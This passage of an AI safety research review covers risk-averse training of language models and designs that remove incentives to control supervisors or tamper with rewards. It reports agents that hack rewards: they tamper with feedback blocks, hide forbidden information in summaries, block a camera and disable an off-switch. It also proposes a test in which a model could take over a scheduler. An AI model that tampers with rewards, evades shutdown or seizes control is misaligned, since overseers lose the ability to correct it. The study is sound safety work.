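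It is also unclear what the models learned. One of the medium-stakes questions offers these options:

- a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and an 86% chance of gaining $28,000
- a 22% chance of losing $70,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000

With α = 0.01, losing $70,000 is so bad that it outweighs every other outcome, so the agent picks the first option. A model could get this right by always choosing the option with the smaller chance of the worst loss, but that rule would make it far too cautious about ordinary bets.

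Other methods make models averse to low reward instead. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies CVaR to the training reward to improve answers to the hardest prompts. The model did better on those prompts than models with standard training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model whose level of risk aversion users can adjust as it runs. Both methods could reduce rare harmful answers, but aversion to low reward would not make an AI content with a small salary.

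### Training from a written character

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach risk aversion as part of a model's character. They wrote short first-person descriptions that included lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and the CARA formula with α = 0.01. A copy of the model with the description in its instructions acted as the teacher. The student answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions without seeing the description, and training moved its choice of words closer to the teacher's. None of the training questions used the format of the test.

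The researchers did this with 12 versions of the description on two Qwen and two Gemma models. They also repeated Zhang and colleagues' training on the same four models.

| Model | Untrained | Worked answers | With ties | Answer pairs | Best character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41% | 69% | 46% | 41% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4% | 63% | 58% | 7% | 87% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6% | 12% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
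| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 34% | 87% | 4% | 97% |

*How often each model cooperated at astronomical stakes*

No method worked well on all four models. Character training did best on both Gemma models but had much less effect on the Qwen models, although all four behaved cautiously when the description was in their instructions. The comparison favours character training somewhat, because the table shows the best of 12 versions but only one run of every other method.

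In the description, statements about what the model is like worked better than instructions about what to do in a given situation, and worked examples usually made the results worse. Some of the improvement may come from character training in general, since a description of someone who looks after a small-town mineral collection also raised Gemma-4-12B's cooperation at astronomical stakes, from 4% to 12%.

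The best version of Gemma-4-31B, the most successful model in the table, also had the most serious failure. Dhoot and colleagues gave each model 64 choices in which an agent with α = 0.01 should take a favourable gamble but a much more cautious agent should not. Gemma got all 64 wrong. When asked to divide a budget between a safe option and a gamble, it put nothing into the gamble every time, usually without any calculation. Its 97% score therefore doesn't show that it learned the intended degree of caution. Too much caution can also be dangerous, as in Forethought's example of the AI that steals $10.

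The Qwen models did better when the researchers changed the form of the question by hiding the decision inside a larger task, replacing numbers with words such as "likely", or asking the model to act through a software tool. Across these tests and the budget task, the best Qwen students made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% after Zhang and colleagues' training. The new formats may have helped partly because models were told to think briefly and answer with a letter in the original test, but had room to calculate in the new ones.

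Caution about money carried over only partly to other things. The best version of Gemma-4-31B made the CARA choice in 81% of questions about computing time, up from 23%, but in only 15% of questions about saving lives, the same as before training. The model's choices also changed little when the money belonged to a user. That may be a success, since the description included an instruction to follow users' own preferences about their money.

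### Side effects of the training

Dhoot and colleagues also checked whether the training changed other attitudes, using AI-written multiple-choice questions from an earlier study. The table compares each untrained model with the average of its 12 trained versions.

| Answers showing | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | 73% → 64% | 51% → 97% | 53% → 81% | 51% → 97% |
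| Preference for immediate reward | 55% → 68% | 25% → 43% | 33% → 72% | 7% → 26% |
| Power-seeking | 83% → 88% | 82% → 89% | 91% → 91% | 89% → 89% |
| Survival instinct | 48% → 64% | 68% → 78% | 69% → 74% | 79% → 73% |
| Wealth-seeking | 72% → 70% | 71% → 74% | 79% → 77% | 81% → 80% |

All four models became more inclined to prefer immediate reward, possibly because later rewards are usually less certain. A model that has learned to prefer reliable payment may therefore have also learned to prefer prompt payment. This could make an AI easier to deter with a steady wage, but it could also lead the AI to neglect later dangers, like the adviser in Steven Byrnes's example that takes $500 now for useless advice about its successor.

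The answers on power and survival are more direct evidence of whether risk-averse agents seek control, but the results are mixed. Power-seeking scores rose by five to seven points on the two smaller models and hardly changed on the larger ones. Survival-instinct scores rose on three models and fell on the fourth. If risk aversion reliably made these models want to protect themselves, the scores should have risen on all four.

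But these questions may not measure the traits they are named after. The researchers also trained Gemma-4-31B on a risk-seeking character that says no amount of resources is enough. The model's wealth-seeking score fell from 81% to 27%, and its power-seeking score from 89% to 52%. By contrast, the character that looks after minerals scored 93% for wealth-seeking. The wealth-seeking score is therefore a poor guide to what either character would do with real money.

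Training hardly changed general ability. Average scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the untrained models'. The trained models also became somewhat less likely to treat their own choice as evidence of what similar agents would choose. Dhoot and colleagues welcome this, because an AI that expects all its copies to choose as it does might see many separate gambles as one large one and drift towards risk neutrality. A true CARA agent would not drift in this way, but a trained model may only approximate CARA.

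### Testing whether risk aversion leads to control

None of these experiments gave a risk-averse language model a real opportunity to reduce uncertainty by taking control. In the questions about cooperating and rebelling, the target agent would always reject rebellion, so greater risk aversion could only favour cooperation. The experiments on reward tampering did not vary the agents' attitude to risk. The agents that stopped the particles received a reward for doing so.

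A better test would let a model do a long task for real pay in an isolated computer system. Suppose the model earns 100 if the task succeeds, but a supervisor's scheduling program has a 10% chance of cancelling the job, which would leave the model without pay. The model finds that it could take over the scheduler without permission. If this works, the job can't be cancelled, but the effort reduces the model's pay to 88. If it fails, the supervisor notices and ends the job without pay. In half of the runs, failure would also cost the model 100 in savings.

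| Agent | Failure ends the job | Failure also costs savings |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Never | Never |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| CARA, α = 0.05 | 90.5% | 99.94% |

*Chance of success above which each agent would take over the scheduler*

The risk-neutral agent never takes over, because leaving the scheduler alone yields 90 on average, while taking over yields only 88 even when success is certain. Both CARA agents take over if they are confident enough of success. The more risk-averse of the two will act on a lower chance of success than the other when failure loses only the job, but needs a higher chance when failure also loses savings. If trained models followed this pattern, their choices would depend on their attitude to risk, but if they left the scheduler alone however likely success was, something else would be stopping them from taking over.

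The researchers would need several versions of the same model, including an untrained one, versions with different levels of risk aversion, and one trained on an unrelated character. They would first measure each version's attitude to risk with ordinary gambles. They would then tell each version the odds of a successful takeover, which could range from 50% to 100%, and let it check those odds in practice runs.

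Another condition would replace the takeover with a permitted backup service that had the same costs and odds. A model that bought the backup but left the scheduler alone would pay for certainty but not break rules to get it. If a model took over the scheduler as often as it bought the backup, it would be treating the supervisor as another hazard. The researchers would need about 140 runs per condition to distinguish a 5% takeover rate from a 15% rate.

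The model might still behave well only because it suspected a test, so the researchers would have to make the opportunity look accidental and check the model's reasoning for mentions of being tested. The pay would also have to matter to the model. If it had no use for the money, the experiment would show only how well it could imitate an agent that did.

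## Limiting which uncertainties an agent may reduce

If a model did take over the scheduler in such a test, its developers could try changing how risk-averse it is, but more risk aversion can strengthen or weaken its motive to take over. They could instead change which risks it is averse to, aiming for an agent that is careful about hazards in its task but gains nothing from making people, or its own reward signal, more predictable.

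### Splitting the variance

Let R be the agent's return and H what people do while it works. The variance of R has two parts:

Var(R) = E[Var(R|H)] + Var(E[R|H]).

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew what people were going to do, averaged over their possible actions. The second part is the uncertainty that comes from people, measured by how much the average return varies with their behaviour.

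Suppose mishaps in the task contribute a variance of 100 to the return. People's interventions contribute another 400, because they are equally likely to raise the return by 20 or lower it by 20. A mean-variance agent with λ = 0.05 would give up as much as 0.05 × 400 = 20 in expected return to prevent the interventions, but only 5 to make the task perfectly reliable. If designers penalise only the variance from mishaps, the agent will still give up as much as 5 for reliability but nothing to control people.

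CARA utility does not achieve this by itself. Independent background risk doesn't affect a CARA agent's other choices, but the agent would still give up as much as about 13 units of R to remove it here if α = 0.1. Designers could calculate the certainty equivalent separately for each thing people might do (H) and then take the ordinary average, E[CE(R|H)]. The agent would then be risk-averse about the task but risk-neutral about what people do.

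Even the first part can give the agent a reason to influence people if some interventions make the task riskier than others. Suppose two kinds of intervention are equally likely, and the task's variance is 150 after the first and 50 after the second. Preventing the first kind would cut the average variance from 100 to 50.

A bigger problem is that interventions often lower the agent's average return. If people intervene half the time and each intervention reduces the agent's return by 40, the variance from people is still 400, but the average return also falls by 20.

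| Effect of interventions | Penalty on all variance | Penalty on task variance only |
|---|---|---|
| Raise or lower the return by 20, with equal odds | 20 | 0 |
| Lower the return by 40, half the time | 40 | 20 |

*Most an agent with λ = 0.05 pays to prevent interventions*

The 20 that remains in the last row does not come from risk aversion, since a risk-neutral agent would give up the same amount. To remove it, designers have to find every way the agent's actions affect its return through people.

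### Finding incentives in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) looks for such routes with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose nodes stand for the agent's decision, its utility and the other relevant variables. An arrow means one variable directly affects another, and an arrow from a variable into the decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses.

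An agent has an incentive to control a variable X if its choice of effect on X would matter to its expected utility, supposing it could make that choice separately from all its other effects. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to the utility.

In one example, a system recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Because the posts affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks, the system has an incentive to manipulate those opinions. Designers can remove this incentive by rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using a separately trained model of the user's original tastes. The system is then still rewarded for finding posts the user would like, but no longer for changing the user's opinions.

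In the diagram for the intervention example, the agent's action affects people's behaviour, which affects the return. The diagram is the same for both rows of the table, although the value of control ranges from 0 to 40. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives. It shows where a motive to control people could arise, but the strength of that motive depends partly on the agent's attitude to risk.

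An incentive also differs from an intention. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether the best policies would benefit from control.

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), language-model agents draw causal influence diagrams of their own tasks and revise them as they work. This may help an agent notice dangers, but designers who want to remove an incentive should not rely on the agent's own diagram, because a missing arrow could hide that incentive.

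### Scoring plans as if people behaved normally

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) offer a general way to break these chains in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective scores each plan by the return it would bring if the delicate variables behaved as they would have under some default action. The plan's other effects count as usual.

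Suppose that by default people intervene half the time, that each intervention lowers the agent's score by 40, and that the agent could prevent interventions by giving up 1 point. The score is calculated as if people still intervened half the time, so prevention only lowers it by 1. The agent therefore has no motive to prevent interventions, either to raise its expected score or to reduce the variance.

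Even if people's behaviour is protected, an agent could make that behaviour ineffective. For example, it could leave people free to press a stop button but disconnect the button. People would press it as often as before, and the agent's average return would still rise by 20. Designers would have to treat the button's connection as delicate too.

Designers also have to choose the default for the delicate variables. The most principled method is to simulate how these variables would change if the agent followed a trusted policy. Designers can also use a rule for how the variables usually change, or hold them at their current values. For plans of more than one step, experiments alone generally can't identify the effects needed to compute the score, so designers must rely on simulations or further assumptions.

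In a small test, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short route. Taking the long route earns 1, and pushing the person into a river to take the short route earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent whose plans are scored as if the person stayed put takes the long route. When a tenth of this agent's actions were random, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short route. By the same logic, an agent whose plans are scored as if its stop button stayed as it was would not break the button, but would take advantage of one that was already broken.

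Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also simulated a recommender system whose users grow to like whatever it shows them. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But tastes still changed, as they did even when the recommendations were random, because an agent can change people without having an incentive to do so. They therefore consider their method safe only for variables that are unlikely to be harmed unless someone tries to influence them.

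### Asking about one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to the reward signal. At each step, the agent takes one action and asks a supervisor about another, drawn independently from the same policy. The answer changes only how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about.

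Suppose the supervisor scores honest work at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. In ordinary training, tampering scores 10 and work scores 1. With decoupling, an agent that tampers half the time receives an average score of 6 when it asks about work and 5 when it asks about tampering. The average for work is 1 higher however often the agent tampers. Work also has higher expected utility under any increasing utility function over the score, so risk aversion doesn't restore the motive to tamper.

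The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks records the feedback, and the agents can push the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
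| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the blocks cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Agents in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so their 6% is a reasonable estimate of how often agents disturb them by accident. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and the agent tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Most of the improvement came from using approval, which judges one action at a time, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. Each result averages only a few training runs.

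Decoupled approval needs a supervisor who can judge the long-term consequences of actions, including ones the agent does not take. In the tests, the supervisor was a network trained on untampered rewards, so the results don't show whether people could do this. The guarantee also assumes that tampering raises all of the supervisor's scores by the same amount. It would fail if, for example, an agent persuaded its supervisor that tampering was a good idea, because this would raise only the score for tampering.

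### Goals that an agent can learn but not choose

An agent that learns its goal from people might influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whichever goal the parent recommends. The child would get a reward of 10 from banking and 1 from medicine. If the child knows that its mother will say banking and its father medicine, it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

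A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it expects to learn. The agent can still manipulate such a process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent normally earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns reward if the other side wins. Either way, there is an even chance that the agent will be rewarded for a White win rather than a Black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

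The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. For example, designers could tell an agent to follow the instructions they would have put in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent could still forge the instructions, but that would not change what the designers would have written.

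Armstrong and colleagues tested the difference in a small grid world where both parents would recommend medicine. An ordinary learner avoided asking either parent and collected the banker's money. It earned 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 under the correct goal. An agent whose goal was whatever the mother would have recommended went straight to the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9.

The drawback is that designers must decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Protecting a goal from the agent's influence can therefore conflict with letting people correct it later.

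### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove later rewards from training altogether. The reward for each step is

r = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the outcome. Training then gives the agent no reason to prepare for later evaluations, whether by blocking a sensor or by making its supervisor more predictable. Using influence diagrams, the researchers prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

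They compared MONA with ordinary training in three tasks:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write easy tests and poor code. With MONA it earned less reward but did better on hidden tests.
- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made decisions from the summaries. In the data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. Ordinary training led the model to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. With MONA it did not, and it scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.
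- An agent in a grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole. With ordinary training it used a box to block the camera that would have ended the task, so that it could earn the reward twice. With MONA it pushed in one box.

Penalizing the variance of the whole return would make the agent consider later rewards again, which MONA is designed to prevent. Any caution about future hazards has to come from the overseer, who could, for instance, score a step that leads to the hazard gamble at 84 instead of 90.

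MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer does not recognise as good. The researchers doubt that it could produce a move like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which expert Go players at first thought was a mistake. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. The researchers did not recommend using it for the AI systems of the time.

The method also fails if approval depends on outcomes. When the researchers based approval on the decisions a frozen model made from the summaries, the agent learned to signal nationality to that model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the grid-world experiment, notes that approval based entirely on outcomes would recreate ordinary training.

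### Charging for extra power

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use a method that doesn't require a list of things to protect. It penalises any action that changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

reward = R(s, a) − κ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could expect on another goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and κ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) shows why penalising gains matters, using a test in which an agent can disable its off-switch. The full version passed the test, but a version that penalised only losses failed because avoiding shutdown does not reduce the agent's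 abilities.

Turner and colleagues tried the method in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where an agent has to create or remove some patterns of cells and can damage others along the way. They measured ability using a single randomly generated goal. Across the four tasks, side effects fell to 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of the level caused by an agent trained without the penalty, and reward was lower in only one task. Training took eight hours on a graphics processor instead of six. When the penalty was too large, the agent stopped moving. These results concern accidental damage, so the much simpler off-switch test is better evidence about control.

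The penalty discourages control without removing what the agent gains from it, so a more risk-averse agent may accept the penalty. In the earlier example, preventing interventions that lose the agent 40 is worth 40 to an agent that dislikes all variance with λ = 0.05, and 100 to one with λ = 0.2. If designers penalise only the task's variance, preventing them is worth 20 to both agents.

### Asking instead of controlling

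Some of an agent's uncertainty about people comes from chance, as when nobody yet knows whether a supervisor will be called away tomorrow. It can also come from the agent's ignorance of something the supervisor already knows, such as what the agent should do. A well-designed agent would ask questions to reduce its ignorance, but it would not try to make people more predictable by restricting what they can do. Its doubt about what people want also gives it a reason to defer to them in the off-switch game.

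If designers told the agent to ignore all risk that comes from people, risk aversion would give it no extra reason to ask. Under some ways of scoring plans, a risk-averse agent even prefers not to ask. Suppose the parents in the grid world always agree, but the child doesn't know which career they favour. If it asks, it ends up with 9.7 or 0.7 with equal odds, after a deduction for the trip. If it takes the money without asking, the learning process gives it the average of the two reward functions, which comes to 4.9. A risk-neutral agent asks, because asking averages 5.2. But a CARA agent with α = 0.1 values asking at only 4.2, which is less than 4.9, so it takes the money without asking.

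Taking the money is worth 9.9 if the parents favour banking and −0.1 if they favour medicine, so the 4.9 is an average, not a certain value. An agent that applies its utility function to each possibility before averaging values this gamble at 3.7, so it asks. Designers should therefore make the agent treat its uncertainty about what people want as a risk, even if it ignores the risk from what people do.

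Influence diagrams can express this difference. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has value of information if the agent would benefit from knowing it before deciding, and value of control if the agent would benefit from setting it. Designers want an agent that benefits from knowing people's wishes but has no way to raise its score by changing them. They may also want it to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button.

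An agent that knows when its supervisor is likely to intervene can use that information either to cooperate or to avoid being stopped. An agent's questions can also influence the answers, and it can choose whom to ask, as the child does. Asking is a safe way to reduce uncertainty only if the answers reveal the agent's goal rather than create it.

### Choosing what to protect

Most of these methods require people to decide what the agent should not influence, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a complicated ethical decision. If designers protect a supervisor's decisions but forget the person who sets the agent's budget, the agent can still gain by influencing that person.

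A poor choice of default can also make an agent careless. Suppose a fast method earns an extra 10 if nobody interrupts it but loses 100 if somebody does, and people interrupt half the time, so the method loses 45 on average. If the default is that nobody interrupts, the agent will score the method at +10 and use it.

A path-specific objective gives no weight to side effects on protected variables. If a method earns 1 more but disables the supervisor's alarm, the objective includes the gain but not the damage. Designers could add a penalty for disabling the alarm, but they often protect a variable because they can't say what changes to it are worth. A penalty on changes in ability might account for some of this damage.

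Finally, a trained model may not learn the objective its designers chose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out that MONA removes the encouragement to cheat over several steps, but the model could still do so for other reasons. Uesato and colleagues likewise leave open whether an agent with no reason to tamper during training might still tamper later.

The scheduler experiment could test whether a model had learned the intended objective. Suppose that the job again yields 100 and has a 10% chance of being cancelled, and that taking over the scheduler always works. The agents in the table all have CARA utility with α = 0.01 but differ in how they treat risk from people.

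| How the agent treats cancellation by people | Takeover costs 12 | Takeover costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| As a risk like any other | Takes over | Takes over |
| With risk neutrality | Leaves it alone | Takes over |
| As if it always happened at the default rate | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |

If a machine fault caused the same 10% chance of cancellation, all three agents should pay either price to repair it. A model that left both the scheduler and the fault alone would not have learned to distinguish people from other sources of risk. It might just tend not to pay for certainty.
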